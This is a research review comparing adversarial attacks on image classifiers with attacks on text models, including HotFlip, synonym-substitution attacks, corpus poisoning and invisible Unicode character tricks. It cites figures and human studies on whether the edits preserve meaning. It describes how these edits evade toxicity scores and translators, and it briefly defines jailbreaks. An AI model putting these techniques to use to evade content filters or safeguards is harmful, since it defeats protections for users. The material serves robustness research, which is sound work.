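Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016), in *Crafting Adversarial Input Sequences for Recurrent Neural Networks*, applied the Jacobian method, which they had used on digits, to a network that labels film reviews as positive or negative. The network was an LSTM, which reads one word at a time and carries a running summary forward. This loop complicates computing the gradient, so they unfolded it into a chain with one copy of the network for each word. The dictionary had 10,000 common words, each with an embedding of 128 numbers.

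The model represents each word in a review as 128 numbers, and the Jacobian gives a slope for each number. The attacker uses the slopes to decide which numbers to raise and which to lower. An attacker could change pixel values directly, but a word's new numbers must belong to a word in the dictionary, so the attack chooses the word whose numbers differ from the old word's most nearly in those directions. It replaces words in this way until the label changes.

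Because the rule compares only signs, it can lead to a poor choice. Suppose an embedding has three numbers with equally steep slopes, and the attacker wants them to go up, down and up. One candidate changes them by 0.1, −0.1 and 0.1, and another by 2, −3 and −0.1. An attacker following the rule chooses the first because all three signs match, although the effect predicted from the slopes is about 16 times as large for the second.

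The attack changed the label of all 2,000 training reviews. It replaced an average of 9.18 words in reviews that averaged 71.06 words, or about 13 percent of the words, compared with 4 percent of the pixels in the digit attack. In one review, replacing the first word, "I", with "Excellent" was enough: "Excellent wouldn't rent this one even on dollar rental night." A reader would still take the review as negative, but would notice that something was wrong with the sentence.

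This shows that the method carries over to text, but the figures are weak evidence. The network classified every training review correctly but only 78.21 percent of the test reviews, so it had partly memorised the reviews under attack. Papernot and colleagues left grammar to future work and did not check whether people would still give the altered reviews their original labels.

### HotFlip's estimate

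Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, used the sizes of the slopes as well as their signs. Their main target was a news classifier that reads individual characters. Let J be the training error, which the attacker wants to raise. Replacing character a with character b lowers one entry of the one-hot vector from 1 to 0 and raises another from 0 to 1. If the slopes stayed the same throughout this change, the rise in J would be

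estimated rise = (slope of J for b) − (slope of J for a)

Suppose the slopes at the last letter of "mood" are 0.2 for d, 0.5 for n and 1.4 for P. The estimated rise is then 0.3 for changing d to n and 1.2 for changing d to P. One forward and one backward pass through the network give the slopes for every character at every position, so the attacker can rank all single replacements without testing any of them.

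The same estimate works for words. A word's one-hot entry affects the network only through its embedding, so the slope for that entry is the embedding multiplied by g, the gradient of J with respect to the embedding at that position. Subtracting the old word's slope from the new one's gives

estimated rise = g · (new embedding − old embedding)

where the dot means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding the results. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) writes the estimate in this form and uses it to choose words that make a model's written reasoning less useful for training a copy.

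GRS's add score for a pixel is the same product with the sign reversed. An attacker can set each colour channel of a pixel separately but can't change the numbers in a word's embedding separately, so for text the attacker has to calculate the product for every word in the vocabulary and choose the word with the largest.

To make several changes, Ebrahimi and colleagues used a beam search that kept the ten most promising altered texts after each step and computed new gradients for each. They describe the result of r replacements as an example "within an L0 distance of r from the original". The attack could also insert and delete characters, which they treated as a series of replacements.

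The HotFlip attack could change up to 10 percent of a text's characters. On average, it had to change 4.18 percent to make the network at least 50 percent confident in a wrong label. When the required confidence was 90 percent, it still succeeded on more than 90 percent of the texts. In a 98-character news item about Soweto's birthday, changing "mood" to "mooP" switched the label from World to Sci/Tech. That edit changed about one percent of the characters, though the network had been only 57 percent confident in World beforehand.

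Changing one character is a small edit to the text, but it can greatly change the network's internal representation of a word. After "local" became "loral", the closest words to it in that representation included "moral" and "coral", and "local" was no longer among the top five.

### Where both estimates fail

HotFlip uses the gradient at the old word to estimate the error at the new one, which may be far away. In a made-up example, each embedding has two numbers, u and v, and the error is J = 2 + 3v − v² − u. The old word is "dull", at (1, 0), where J is 1 and the gradient is (−1, 3).

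| New word | Embedding | Estimated rise | Real rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| slow | (0.5, 0.5) | 2.0 | 1.75 |
| quiet | (1, 3) | 9.0 | 0 |
| dreary | (1.5, 0) | −0.5 | −0.5 |

The estimate ranks "quiet" far above the other replacements, but replacing "dull" with "quiet" leaves the error unchanged. The error rises on the way from one word to the other, then falls back to its starting value. In the four-pixel classifier, the gradient was wrong in the opposite way, ranking the most useful pixel last.

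GRS's error bound also applies to words. The estimate can be wrong by up to λ × distance² / 2, where distance is measured between the two embeddings and λ is the fastest rate at which the gradient can change. In this example λ is 2. The bound is 9 for "quiet", which equals the actual error, and 0.5 for "slow", where the actual error is 0.25.

Measurements on real networks fit this picture. *Corpus Poisoning via Approximate Greedy Gradient Descent* (2024), which studies attacks that plant misleading texts in a search engine's collection, found that the gradient identified the best token replacement 9 percent of the time and came within the top ten 58 percent of the time. The estimate is therefore good for shortlisting replacements but unreliable for choosing the final one. The gradient was also often a poor guide to the effect of adding a pixel.

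Attackers have dealt with this problem in similar ways for text and images. *How Perturbations Propagate* (2026) describes a test of language models that picks positions at random, uses the gradient to shortlist 50 tokens for each, and keeps a replacement only if it raises the model's real error. GRS checks pixel changes in much the same way, using the margin. *GlitchMiner* (2024) instead searches among nearby tokens, where the gradient estimate is more accurate. This is harder with pixels if the attacker wants to use extreme colours.

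The searches can also get stuck in the same way. *Corpus Poisoning via Approximate Greedy Gradient Descent* points out that HotFlip can keep returning to replacements it has already rejected, because the gradient doesn't change until the text does. In *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss*, removing GRS's rule against repeating rejected proposals weakened the attack, raising robust accuracy by 1.1 to 2.0 percentage points on three robust ImageNet networks.

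### Reviews, genes and graphs

Kuleshov, Nikishin and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying and Understanding Adversarial Examples in Discrete Input Spaces*, tried to cover every kind of discrete input with one definition. An altered input x′ counts as adversarial if the model gives it the attacker's chosen label and

d(x, x′) ≤ γ

where d measures how far the two inputs differ in meaning and γ is a limit. If x is an image and d is the ℓ2 or ℓ∞ distance, this is the ordinary definition for dense attacks. The researcher has to choose a suitable d for each subject:

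- For spam emails, Yelp reviews and news articles, the attack could replace a word only with one of its 20 nearest neighbours in a set of embeddings built to capture synonyms. For reviews and news, the new text also had to be about as probable as the old one.
- For mouse genes, it could swap a three-letter unit of DNA only for another that encodes the same amino acid, so the gene still produced the same protein.
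- For graphs of protein data, it could only reorder the rows of the table that lists the connections, which leaves the graph itself unchanged.

The attack tries every permitted replacement, keeps the one that helps most, and repeats. It needs no gradient. The table gives the accuracy, in percent, of an LSTM on the first four tasks and of a graph network on the last. A dash means the study gives no figure.

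| Task | Unaltered | Random edits | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | 99.1 | 98.6 | 39.8 |
| Yelp reviews | 94.7 | 94.5 | 33.2 |
| Fake news | 93.1 | 94.6 | 30.0 |
| Genes | 94.6 | – | 8.9 |
| Protein graphs | 65.4 | – | 30.1 |

Elsewhere the study gives 5.9 percent for an LSTM on Yelp reviews under attack, without explaining the difference. The attack replaced about 10 percent of the words in a text and 9 to 10 percent of the letters in a gene. Random edits did almost no harm, so the damage depends on which changes the attacker picks, as it does with noise added to images of digits.

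The gene result is perhaps the best evidence in the study, because the protein is certain to stay the same and nobody has to judge whether two words are synonyms. The graph result is weaker evidence, since a network designed to ignore row order would be immune.

Kuleshov and colleagues asked people to label 100 original texts per task and their altered versions. Accuracy fell from 93 to 87 percent on reviews and from 64 to 58 percent on news, but rose from 87 to 93 percent on spam. Most of the altered texts therefore seem to have kept their meaning, but not all. In one negative review, the attack changed "worst" to "largest" and "chewy" to "succulent".

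The study's explanation for these examples only partly supports the view that text and image examples have the same cause. Kuleshov and colleagues attribute them to chance patterns in the training data, which they call "specific to discrete spaces". Suppose 10,000 words have nothing to do with whether a review is positive, and we expect each to appear 50 times in positive reviews and 50 times in negative ones. The logarithm of the ratio between a word's two counts roughly follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.2, the square root of 1/50 + 1/50. By chance, about 200 of the words will appear at least 1.5 times as often in the positive reviews. If "definitely" is one of them and "certainly" is not, an attacker can replace "certainly" with "definitely" and raise the network's positive score for a review without changing the review's meaning.

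They also propose a cause that text does share with images. After the network converts words into embeddings, its later layers can have the same weaknesses as an image network's. When they trained the gene LSTM on slightly perturbed embeddings, its accuracy under attack rose from 8.9 to 33.9 percent, which suggests that the attack had been exploiting some of these weaknesses.

### What the view commits its holders to

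Text edits are the same phenomenon only if they fool the model without changing the true label, since otherwise the model's new answer may be right. Character edits meet this condition well. In a test by Ebrahimi and colleagues, people classified 87.49 percent of the original news texts correctly and 85.71 percent of the altered ones. Word edits are more difficult, because changing "good" to "bad" in a film review should change the label. Ebrahimi and colleagues therefore allowed only replacements with a similar embedding and the same part of speech. Under these limits, one or two replacements fooled a sentiment classifier on just 41 reviews, or 2 percent of those it had classified correctly. Later word attacks succeed far more often, but they also replace more words.

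The view also depends on the search working in much the same way for images and text, and this is the strongest part of its case. HotFlip and GRS use the same estimate, and it fails for the same reason in both. Searches that collect useful changes one at a time work for both images and text because the effects of separate changes combine in a fairly orderly way. For pixels, the effects nearly add up. *Discrete Adversarial Attacks and Submodular Optimization with Applications to Text Classification* (2018) proves a related property for two simplified kinds of text classifier: a replacement never helps the attacker more after other replacements than it would have before them.

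A shared cause is harder to establish, because two weaknesses can respond to the same remedy without having the same cause. Some methods do carry over. *That Is a Suspicious Reaction!* (Mosca, Rando-Ramirez and colleagues, 2022) adapted a way of detecting adversarial images to text by measuring how the margin changes after hiding each word in turn, and the adapted method mostly beat the best earlier detector. Adversarial training also has similar limits for images and text. Image networks trained on dense perturbations gain only limited protection against sparse ones. Likewise, training HotFlip's news classifier on noisy embeddings lowered the attack success rate only from 98.16 to 87.43 percent, while training on real character replacements lowered it to 69.32 percent.

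A more direct test would be to repeat the mislabelling experiment by Ilyas and colleagues on reviews, using small, meaningless word replacements instead of dense noise. A network trained on the mislabelled reviews should do better than guessing on ordinary reviews if the replacements exploit real patterns that people overlook, but not if they exploit only chance patterns in the first network's training data.

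## The case that text edits are a different phenomenon

Three surveys of language research give reasons to treat text edits as a different phenomenon. Belinkov and Glass (2018), in *Analysis Methods in Neural Language Processing*, describe the usual way to make an adversarial example as finding the nearest input that gets a different label. They consider this fairly simple for images, because every quantity is continuous, but for text it is unclear what "nearest" means, and nobody can take a gradient with respect to a word. Zhang, Sheng and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing*, add that people easily notice a small edit to text and that it may change a sentence's meaning. Wang, Wang and Yang (2021), in *Measure and Improve Robustness in NLP Models*, list similar differences and observe that text attackers usually try to preserve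 the meaning rather than hide the change.

Recent papers still take this view. *Evasion Attacks* (2026) calls language "discrete, semantically constrained, and highly sensitive to tokenization". In *Position* (2025), Rando, Zhang and colleagues argue that attacks on language models are harder to define and to find than attacks on image classifiers were.

The case rests on four claims: a word can't be changed by an arbitrarily small amount, readers can see every edit, there is no agreed measure of how far apart two sentences are, and a single word can determine the meaning of a whole sentence. The surveys mostly compare text edits with dense image noise, which makes the difference look large. Sparse image attacks are a harder test of the case because, like text edits, they make a few big changes.

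### Steps that cannot shrink

An attacker can change a pixel by one brightness step, or 1/255 of its range, but cannot change a word by so little. *On the Sentence Embeddings from Pre-trained Language Models* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) reports the distances between word embeddings in BERT, a widely used language model. For the 100 most frequent words, the average distance to the three nearest neighbours was 0.77, while the average length of an embedding was 0.95. For the rarest group of words, the figures were 1.30 and 1.45. Across the frequency groups, even swapping a word for a close neighbour therefore moves its embedding by about 80 to 95 percent of its own length.

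Attacks that rely on small steps don't work on words encoded as ones and zeros. If "dull" is (1, 0, 0, 0) and "fine" is (0, 0, 1, 0), a small step from "dull" towards "fine" gives (0.9, 0, 0.1, 0), which isn't a word. Zhang and colleagues point out that taking small steps in the embeddings has the same problem, because the result usually matches no word in the vocabulary.

The lack of small steps in text rules out only some sparse attacks. σ-zero and sparse PGD use gradual changes, so they wouldn't work on tokens without modification, but Sparse-RS and GRS don't need small steps.

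Rando and colleagues report that searching over tokens is so inefficient that it is close to random search. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) reports that automated attacks on language models typically succeed well under 100 percent of the time, even when the model has no defence. White-box sparse attacks on undefended image classifiers nearly always succeed. But the image attack Sparse-RS is itself a random search, and it beat the older gradient attack on ImageNet. The goals also differ, since the attacks on language models try to extract a harmful answer, which is harder than causing any wrong label. The low success rates are therefore only weak evidence that attacks on language models fail because text is discrete.

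### Edits that readers can see

The claim that text edits are more visible than image edits is strong when the image edit is dense noise, which can be invisible, whereas a reader will notice a misspelt or oddly chosen word. Zhang and colleagues add that a spelling or grammar checker might correct the edit before the model receives it.

The case that text edits are a different phenomenon is much weaker for sparse attacks. A magenta speck on a dog's face is about as noticeable as the capital P in "mooP", and neither changes the right answer.

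Belinkov and Glass distinguish between showing that people still classify an altered text correctly and showing that they didn't notice the change. An adversarial example only has to meet the first standard. Wang and colleagues mention an intermediate case, in which readers can see that the letters of a word are out of order but tend to ignore it.

### Edits that nobody can see

Some text edits are invisible. A computer stores text as numeric codes, one per character, and a font turns the codes into shapes on the screen. Unicode, the standard list of codes, had more than 143,000 characters in 2021. Some look the same as others, and some have no shape at all. In *Bad Characters*, Boucher, Shumailov and colleagues (2021) used these characters to attack language systems. They count an edit as imperceptible if the displayed text doesn't change, or changes too slightly for an average reader to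 notice. The table gives one example of each of their four methods.

| Method | What the reader sees | What the computer stores | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look-alike letter | paypal | one Latin "a" replaced by the Cyrillic letter | Google Translate's Russian changes from "PayPal" to the word for "father" |
| Invisible characters | Oh, what a fool I feel! | the sentence plus five spaces of zero width | the model's probability that this contradicts "I am beyond proud" falls from 99.8 to 0.3 percent |
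| Deletion | You are a coward and a fool. | the sentence plus five stray letters, each followed by a backspace | the toxicity score falls from 96.8 to 8.2 percent |
| Reordering | Send money to account 1234 | 4321, after a code that reverses the display | the French translation gives account 4321 |

One such edit could noticeably reduce a model's performance, and three could make most of the models useless. The edits also work outside the laboratory. In *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS* (2026), messages with invisible and look-alike characters survived delivery by SMS and by RCS, a newer messaging standard, and looked identical on Android phones and iPhones. *Text Processing Like Humans Do* (2019) reports that look-alikes that readers can spot substantially reduced the performance of strong language systems but affected human readers mildly or not at all.

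A reader can see every change of wording but not every change to the stored character codes. The invisible edits are in one respect more like the original adversarial images than bright pixels are, because the reader can't notice them.

Invisible characters, look-alike letters and reordered characters are weaker evidence that attacks on text and images share a cause. An image file stores roughly what the screen shows, whereas a text file stores codes that people never see, and these attacks exploit that difference. A model often replaces a character outside its vocabulary with a general "unknown" token, so it may never receive the word that the reader sees. Boucher and colleagues suggest removing invisible characters, mapping look-alikes to ordinary letters, or reading the text from a picture of it, although they warn that some applications can't use every remedy. A defender can undo many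 of these edits exactly, but can't recover the original colour of an overwritten pixel. In the reordering example, the French correctly translates the stored characters, so the model made a mistake only if we take its input to be the displayed text.

### Three ways to compare two sentences

Researchers commonly measure the distance between sentences in one of three ways. They count edits, compare embeddings, or ask people to rate how similar the meanings are. For embeddings, the usual measure is cosine similarity. If u and v are the two lists of numbers,

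cosine similarity = (u · v) / (length of u × length of v)

The cosine similarity of two lists of numbers is 1 when the lists point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Human ratings of similarity usually run from 0, for no overlap in meaning, to 5, for the same meaning, which is the scale used in *SemEval-2017 Task 1* (2017).

*Crisscrossed Captions* (2020) gives human ratings and two cosine similarities for pairs of photograph captions. One similarity uses GloVe word embeddings and ignores word order, and the other uses the Universal Sentence Encoder (USE), which embeds the whole sentence. The table briefly describes each pair and adds the word-level Levenshtein distance between the full captions.

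| Captions | Word edits | Human rating | GloVe | USE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A man with a racquet on a tennis court / the same caption with "tennis" added before "racquet" | 1 | 5.0 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Coffee and a donut on a yellow tray / donuts on a white plate, on a stove | 9 | 3.1 | 0.94 | 0.39 |
| A park bench with a bird on it / an empty bench with trees behind it | 9 | 2.2 | 0.90 | 0.69 |

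The tennis captions are close by every measure, but the measures give different results for the tray and plate captions. Those captions are nine edits apart, which is most of a twelve-word sentence. GloVe scores them as nearly identical, USE scores them as far apart, and people place them a little above the middle of the scale. The measures also rank the pairs differently. The tray captions and the bench captions are the same number of edits apart, but the tray captions are closer by GloVe and human ratings, and the bench captions are closer by USE.

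Edit counts can also be a poor measure of how much meaning changes. In *Predicting the Semantic Textual Similarity with Siamese CNN and LSTM* (2018), "Fish is being cooked by a woman" and "A woman is cooking fish" have a human similarity rating of 4.9, although turning one into the other takes seven word edits. Adding "not" to "The bearded man is sitting on a train" takes one edit, but the two versions have a rating of only 3.3. Across a standard set of sentence pairs, Li and colleagues found a rank correlation of −0.25 between edit distance and human ratings, where −1 would be perfect. BERT's cosine similarity followed edit distance much more closely, at −0.50, so it partly shares this weakness.

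A fixed cosine threshold doesn't solve the problem, because each model scales its scores differently. In *What Does a Cosine of 0.8 Mean?* (2026), six models ranked sentence pairs nearly equally well, but a threshold of 0.8 accepted 17.5 percent of the pairs with one model and 84.5 percent with another. Pairs that scored near 0.8 had an average human rating of 0.76 with the first model and about 0.2 with the second, after the ratings were rescaled from 0 to 1.

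Negation is a particular problem for text embeddings. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) compares two long sentences about research grants that differ only in the words "very well" and whose embeddings have a cosine of 0.96. Negating one of them raised the cosine to 0.98. Shared wording, the explanation in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* (2026), accounts for this better than the idea that embeddings ignore negation. People usually reverse a statement by changing a word or two, but restate it in mostly new words. In all 180 comparisons, a reversal moved the embedding less than a faithful restatement did. When the experimenters matched the pairs for shared words, the reversal moved it more in 29 of 36 comparisons. The embeddings do change with the reversal, but a threshold loose enough to accept faithful restatements is likely to accept reversals too.

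An attacker needs to know whether an edit has changed the true label, and human ratings don't settle that either. The sentences about the bearded man contradict each other about whether he is sitting on a train, yet their rating of 3.3 is in the upper half of the scale. *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025) argues that the scale mainly measures whether two sentences share a topic.

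This argument largely holds even when text edits are compared with sparse image attacks. Image researchers have no perfect measure of distance either, but changing only 20 pixels in a photograph almost never changes what it shows, so limiting the number of pixels is a workable way to preserve the true label. Limiting an edit to one word is less reliable, because a single word can change the correct label of a text. The difficulty comes from ordinary language rather than from discrete inputs in general. The inputs in the gene experiment by Kuleshov and colleagues were also discrete, but an exact rule determined which edits kept the protein the same.

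Rando and colleagues go further and argue that jailbreaks have no natural limit on how much an attacker can change. Image researchers limit the perturbation because the right answer depends on the picture, and a model that says "dog" after a cat is swapped for a dog has made no mistake. A jailbreak is an input that gets a language model to produce content it is supposed to refuse. That output is harmful whatever the input, so the attacker has no original text to stay close to. This difference is real, but it comes from the task. Sorting reviews or filtering spam still involves an original text and a right answer, so the comparison with sparse attacks can apply there.

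### One word can carry the meaning

Zhang and colleagues point out that deleting a negation can reverse the sentiment of a sentence, whereas changing individual pixels doesn't turn a cat into another animal. In Li and colleagues' example, changing one word turns "I like this restaurant" into "I dislike this restaurant".

If a model labels "I like this restaurant" correctly and gives the same label to every text one word replacement away, it must get "I dislike this restaurant" wrong. So a model can't be fully accurate on short reviews and also ignore every one-word change. The two aims don't conflict when 20 pixels of a photograph change, because no photograph of a dog is 20 pixels away from a photograph of a cat. Wang and colleagues therefore describe a complementary test, in which a small edit deliberately changes the right answer and a robust model should change its output too.

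Replacing one word can change a text's correct label, which affects what an attack finds. A good sentiment model should react strongly when "dislike" replaces "like", so a search that ranks replacements by their effect will tend to put that one near the top. The model's new answer is then correct, so the attack has not exposed an error. A pixel search rarely has this problem, because changing a few pixels of a photograph should hardly ever change the label. Text attackers therefore need extra rules about which words they may use, and under such rules Ebrahimi and colleagues' word attack seldom succeeded.

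Of the four claims, this one does best against sparse attacks, but the difference is still one of degree. Pixel edits can also change what a small picture shows. The saliency-map attack produced recognisable digits on a black image with at most 112 white pixels. In text, most words don't determine the meaning of the whole. If "bearded" is removed, the text still describes a man on a train, and a long review often repeats its verdict several times. The claim is strongest for short texts and for words such as "not".

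### Where the two views part

The disagreement now depends on three factual questions. One is whether the edits that fool a model leave the true label unchanged. If text edits are the same phenomenon as image edits, careful readers should give most of the altered texts their original labels. Otherwise, many edits that seemed to fool the model should turn out to have changed the text's meaning.

The views also differ on how large an edit has to be. Sparse attacks need to change a smaller share of the input in larger images, and the same should be true of longer texts if small effects add up in the same way. But if meaning-preserving edits are too weak or too few, attackers will have to replace a large part of the text.

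Finally, if images and text share a weakness, the same adversarial training should work for both, and the same kind of certificate should be possible for text, with tokens in place of pixels. If text edits are a different phenomenon, a defence that only counts changed positions will either fail to cover harmless rewordings or force the model to ignore words that matter.

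## Does the small change leave the true label alone?

Most attack experiments measure whether the model's answer changes, on the assumption that the right answer doesn't. Researchers can check this assumption only by asking people. They can test whether people notice the alteration or whether it changes their answer. An input stops being adversarial only if the alteration changes people's answers, but researchers have sometimes treated the two questions as one.

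### Digits with extra white pixels

Papernot and colleagues showed digits from their saliency-map attack to 349 people recruited online. The participants said whether each image was a digit and, if so, which one. They named the right digit for 95.3 percent of unaltered images. When the attack had turned up to 14.29 percent of the pixels (112 of 784) white, they were right 90 percent of the time. When it had changed more pixels than that, accuracy dropped to 71 percent.

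The main attack changed at most 112 pixels, which is below the point where people's accuracy fell sharply. Even so, people were about five percentage points less accurate than on unaltered digits. Very roughly, one in twenty of the attack's successes may no longer look like the original digit to a typical viewer. Much of this loss seems to come from setting pixels to full white. When each changed pixel moved by at most 70 percent of the brightness range, people did essentially as well as on the originals, but the attack had to alter more pixels.

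Papernot and colleagues concluded that people cannot perceive the perturbation. Their questions don't support that conclusion, because none of them was about whether a digit looked altered. Someone can easily see stray white dots around a 4 and still call it a 4.

### Twenty-six pixels that do change the digit

Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, set out to change the digit itself while altering as few pixels as possible. They call the results invariance adversarial examples when a model keeps its old label. The right answer has changed, so these are the reverse of ordinary adversarial examples. Their method for an 8, say, goes like this:

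1. Take all the training digits that aren't 8s, and allow small rotations, shifts, shears and changes of size. Find the version that differs from the 8 in the fewest pixels, perhaps a 3.
2. Mark the pixels where the two images differ by more than half the brightness range, and group them into clusters.
3. Copy different combinations of clusters onto the 8, and use a generative model to pick the result that looks most like a 3.

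The last step matters because many of the differences are superficial. Opening the two loops of an 8 helps turn it into a 3, but copying the 3's longer tail doesn't. Dropping the unnecessary clusters halved the number of changed pixels on average.

Forty people then labelled a mixture of altered and unaltered digits. Tramèr and colleagues counted a label as changed if at least 70 percent of the people agreed on the same new digit. This happened for 55 of the 100 images. People kept the original label for 34 and reached no agreement on 18. These counts add up to 107, so at least one of them must be wrong. The successful changes altered 25.9 pixels on average, or 3.3 percent of the image. In one example, changing 20 pixels turned a 3 into a 5.

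Papernot and colleagues changed slightly more pixels on average, and people mostly still gave the images their original labels. The number of changed pixels alone therefore can't determine whether the true label stays the same. Closing a gap or erasing a stroke changes the digit, but changing the same number of pixels scattered around it may not.

One percent of an MNIST image is about a third of what these label changes needed. A photograph can usually be changed more before its true label changes, but how much more depends on the size of the object. The 50 pixels that mislead most ImageNet classifiers would fill a block of about 7 by 7, which could hide only something tiny, but one percent of the picture would cover a distant bird. Tramèr and colleagues give a similar example for the ℓ2 distance. They replaced a goldfinch in a photograph with a pineapple, then added random noise of the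 same ℓ2 size as that change to the original photograph and found that the noise was imperceptible.

### Models that ignore too much

A model trained to ignore small changes may also ignore small changes that alter the true label. Tramèr and colleagues tested this on the altered digits that people had labelled differently from the originals. The table shows each model's accuracy under an ordinary attack that changes up to 25 pixels, where the original label counts as correct. It also shows how often each model gave the altered digits the new label that people chose.

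| Model | Correct under an ordinary 25-pixel attack | Agrees with people on changed digits |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended ResNet-18 | 0% | 80% |
| ℓ0 Sparse, a defence against sparse attacks | 45% | 38% |
| Binary-ABS, a robust MNIST classifier | 63% | 47% |
| ABS, a related classifier | 43% | 58% |
| Adversarial training, ℓ∞ | 0% | 56% |
| Adversarial training, ℓ2 | 40% | 27% |

Every defended model agreed with people less often than the undefended one. The ℓ∞ model did worst in one sense, since it gained no protection from the sparse attack and still missed many real changes. The order among the other models is less regular, and the comparison uses fewer than 100 images, so small differences between models mean little.

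In a second experiment, Tramèr and colleagues trained the same kind of network against ℓ1 attacks with budgets of 5, 10 and 15. Accuracy under the ordinary 25-pixel attack rose from 41 to 59 to 65 percent, but the more robust networks agreed with people less often on the changed digits. This is better evidence of a trade-off, because the networks differed only in the strength of their training.

Even a model proven to resist small changes can be wrong when those changes alter the true label. One model came with a proof that it would keep the right label for at least 87 percent of test digits if every pixel changed by up to 0.4 of the brightness range. A researcher edited 50 digits by hand within that limit, and the model's labels matched people's on only 12 percent of them. The proof was correct, but it assumed that no change within the limit could change the true label.

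A better distance would avoid this, but finding one is as hard as the original task. Tramèr and colleagues call a distance aligned if every input with the same true label as x is closer to x than any input with a different label. With such a distance, anyone could label every new input correctly by keeping one example of each class and choosing the label of the nearest. Conversely, a perfect classifier gives an aligned distance, which is 0 if two inputs have the same label and 1 if they don't. The argument doesn't depend on pixels, so it applies equally to finding a good distance between sentences.

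The available distances also fit poorly with what people notice. *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (2019) describes a behavioural study in which no pixel p-norm, including the count of changed pixels, matched people's perception of small changes. Structural similarity and distances taken from inside a deep network also failed to match it. Of the 32 papers on attacks that the researchers surveyed, 27 used pixel p-norms, and half of those did so because other papers had.

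### What adversarial images do to people

Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues asked whether perturbations made for networks can also mislead people in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018). They built dense perturbations that fooled ten networks at once, with an added layer that blurred each picture roughly as the eye does. Each perturbation could change a pixel's value by up to 32 brightness steps, which is enough to notice. The 38 participants saw each picture for about a fifteenth of a second, followed by flickering noise, and then chose between two answers such as cat and dog.

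People made more mistakes on the adversarial pictures than on pictures with the same perturbation turned upside down. The upside-down version has the same strength but no longer lines up with the picture, so the extra mistakes can't come from noise alone. In another test, people had to choose between two wrong answers, such as cat and dog for an aeroplane perturbed towards "dog". They chose the target class ("dog" in this example) more than half the time in all three groups of pictures.

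Elsayed and colleagues argue that they fooled people without changing the true class, because people with no time limit generally still give the original answer. This is mostly right, but *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) found a small increase in errors even with unlimited time. When telling cats from dogs at 32 steps, people were wrong on 13.5 percent of the adversarial pictures and 8.9 percent of the upside-down controls. The perturbation may have covered details that people needed.

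Their later experiments used weaker perturbations of 2 to 16 steps, with about 390 people in each. Participants saw two versions of the same picture side by side for as long as they liked. For example, they saw two versions of an omelette, one perturbed towards "cat", and had to say which looked more like a cat. At 2 steps, they picked the version that the perturbation favoured 52 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. A network that the researchers had not used to make the perturbations picked it 85.3 percent of the time. When people had to name the object instead, they made few errors even at 16 steps.

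A perturbation can therefore sway a judgement slightly without changing the answer, but it took a forced choice between two nearly identical pictures to reveal this. The results are also weak evidence about sparse attacks. Elsayed and colleagues noticed informally that their perturbations tended to break up or strengthen edges and to alter textures. Such changes involve many neighbouring pixels, so twenty scattered pixels could hardly have the same effect.

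*Humans can decipher adversarial images* (Zhou and Firestone, 2019) provides the closest evidence for sparse changes. Zhou and Firestone showed people 100 of the digits altered by Papernot and colleagues and asked which digit the network had labeled each one as, without allowing the original digit as an answer. Agreement with the network was above chance for 89 percent of the participants and 73 percent of the images. They also tested 22 photographs with a LaVAN patch in the corner. Given the network's label and a random one, people chose the network's label more often than chance on all 22.

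These percentages include anyone above chance, however slightly, so they may overstate the agreement. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* disputes the result, reporting that agreement between people and networks was weak and varied a great deal, and fell to near chance once the experimenters controlled for factors such as the choice of images and the answer options.

These small changes don't alter the true labels. Zhou and Firestone asked people to guess the machine's mistake, not to say what they saw. They compare adversarial images to a cloud that looks like a dog without appearing to be one. A person can see a hint of a 7 in an altered 4 and still read the digit as a 4.

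None of these experiments asked people to label photographs with 20 or 50 brightly coloured specks on them. People believe such photographs keep their true label mainly from looking at examples, although the belief is hard to doubt when the object is large.

### One added word and one replaced word

In text, an edit of the same size can preserve the true label or reverse it. For example, two made-up sentiment models each add up one weight per word and classify a review as positive if the total is above zero. Both give "film" a weight of −0.1 and "funny" a weight of 1.0. The first gives "amusing" −0.3 and "not" −0.4, while the second gives "amusing" 0.8 and "not" −1.5. All other words have zero weight.

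| Review | True label | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|---|
| The film is funny | positive | 0.9, positive | 0.9, positive |
| The film is amusing | positive | −0.4, negative | 0.7, positive |
| The film is not funny | negative | 0.5, positive | −0.6, negative |

Each altered review differs from the original by one word. The first model wrongly changes its answer when "amusing" replaces "funny", so that review is an adversarial example. It also wrongly keeps its answer when "not" is added, which is the same failure that Tramèr and colleagues found in robust digit models. The second model gets both reviews right.

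Suppose two models correctly classify a review as positive, and an experimenter then tests them on two one-word edits, one that keeps the review positive and one that makes it negative. The first model changes its answer only when the review stays positive, so it is wrong about both edits. The second changes its answer only when the review becomes negative, so it is right about both. An experimenter who assumes that a one-word edit never changes the true label would count one successful attack on each model and judge them equally vulnerable. Allowing only synonyms removes the false success against the second model, but the experimenter then needs a reliable way to tell which words are synonyms.

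### How well altered texts keep their meaning

In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) checked TextFooler and GeneticAttack, two well-known attacks that replace words with supposed synonyms until the model's label changes. They showed people the original and altered texts together and asked whether the changes preserved the meaning, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). They required an average rating of at least 4, meaning "agree".

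TextFooler's texts scored 3.28 and GeneticAttack's scored 2.70. In one altered film review, "riveting" became "baffling" and "romantic ride" became "sappy motorbike". Earlier studies often asked people only how similar two texts were, and people can rate texts as highly similar even when their meanings differ.

An automatic checker also found more grammatical errors in the altered text than in the original for 50 percent of TextFooler's examples and 32 percent of GeneticAttack's. Many were mistakes that people rarely make. In 3,115 examples, the number of plural words after "a" or "an" rose from 20 to 294.

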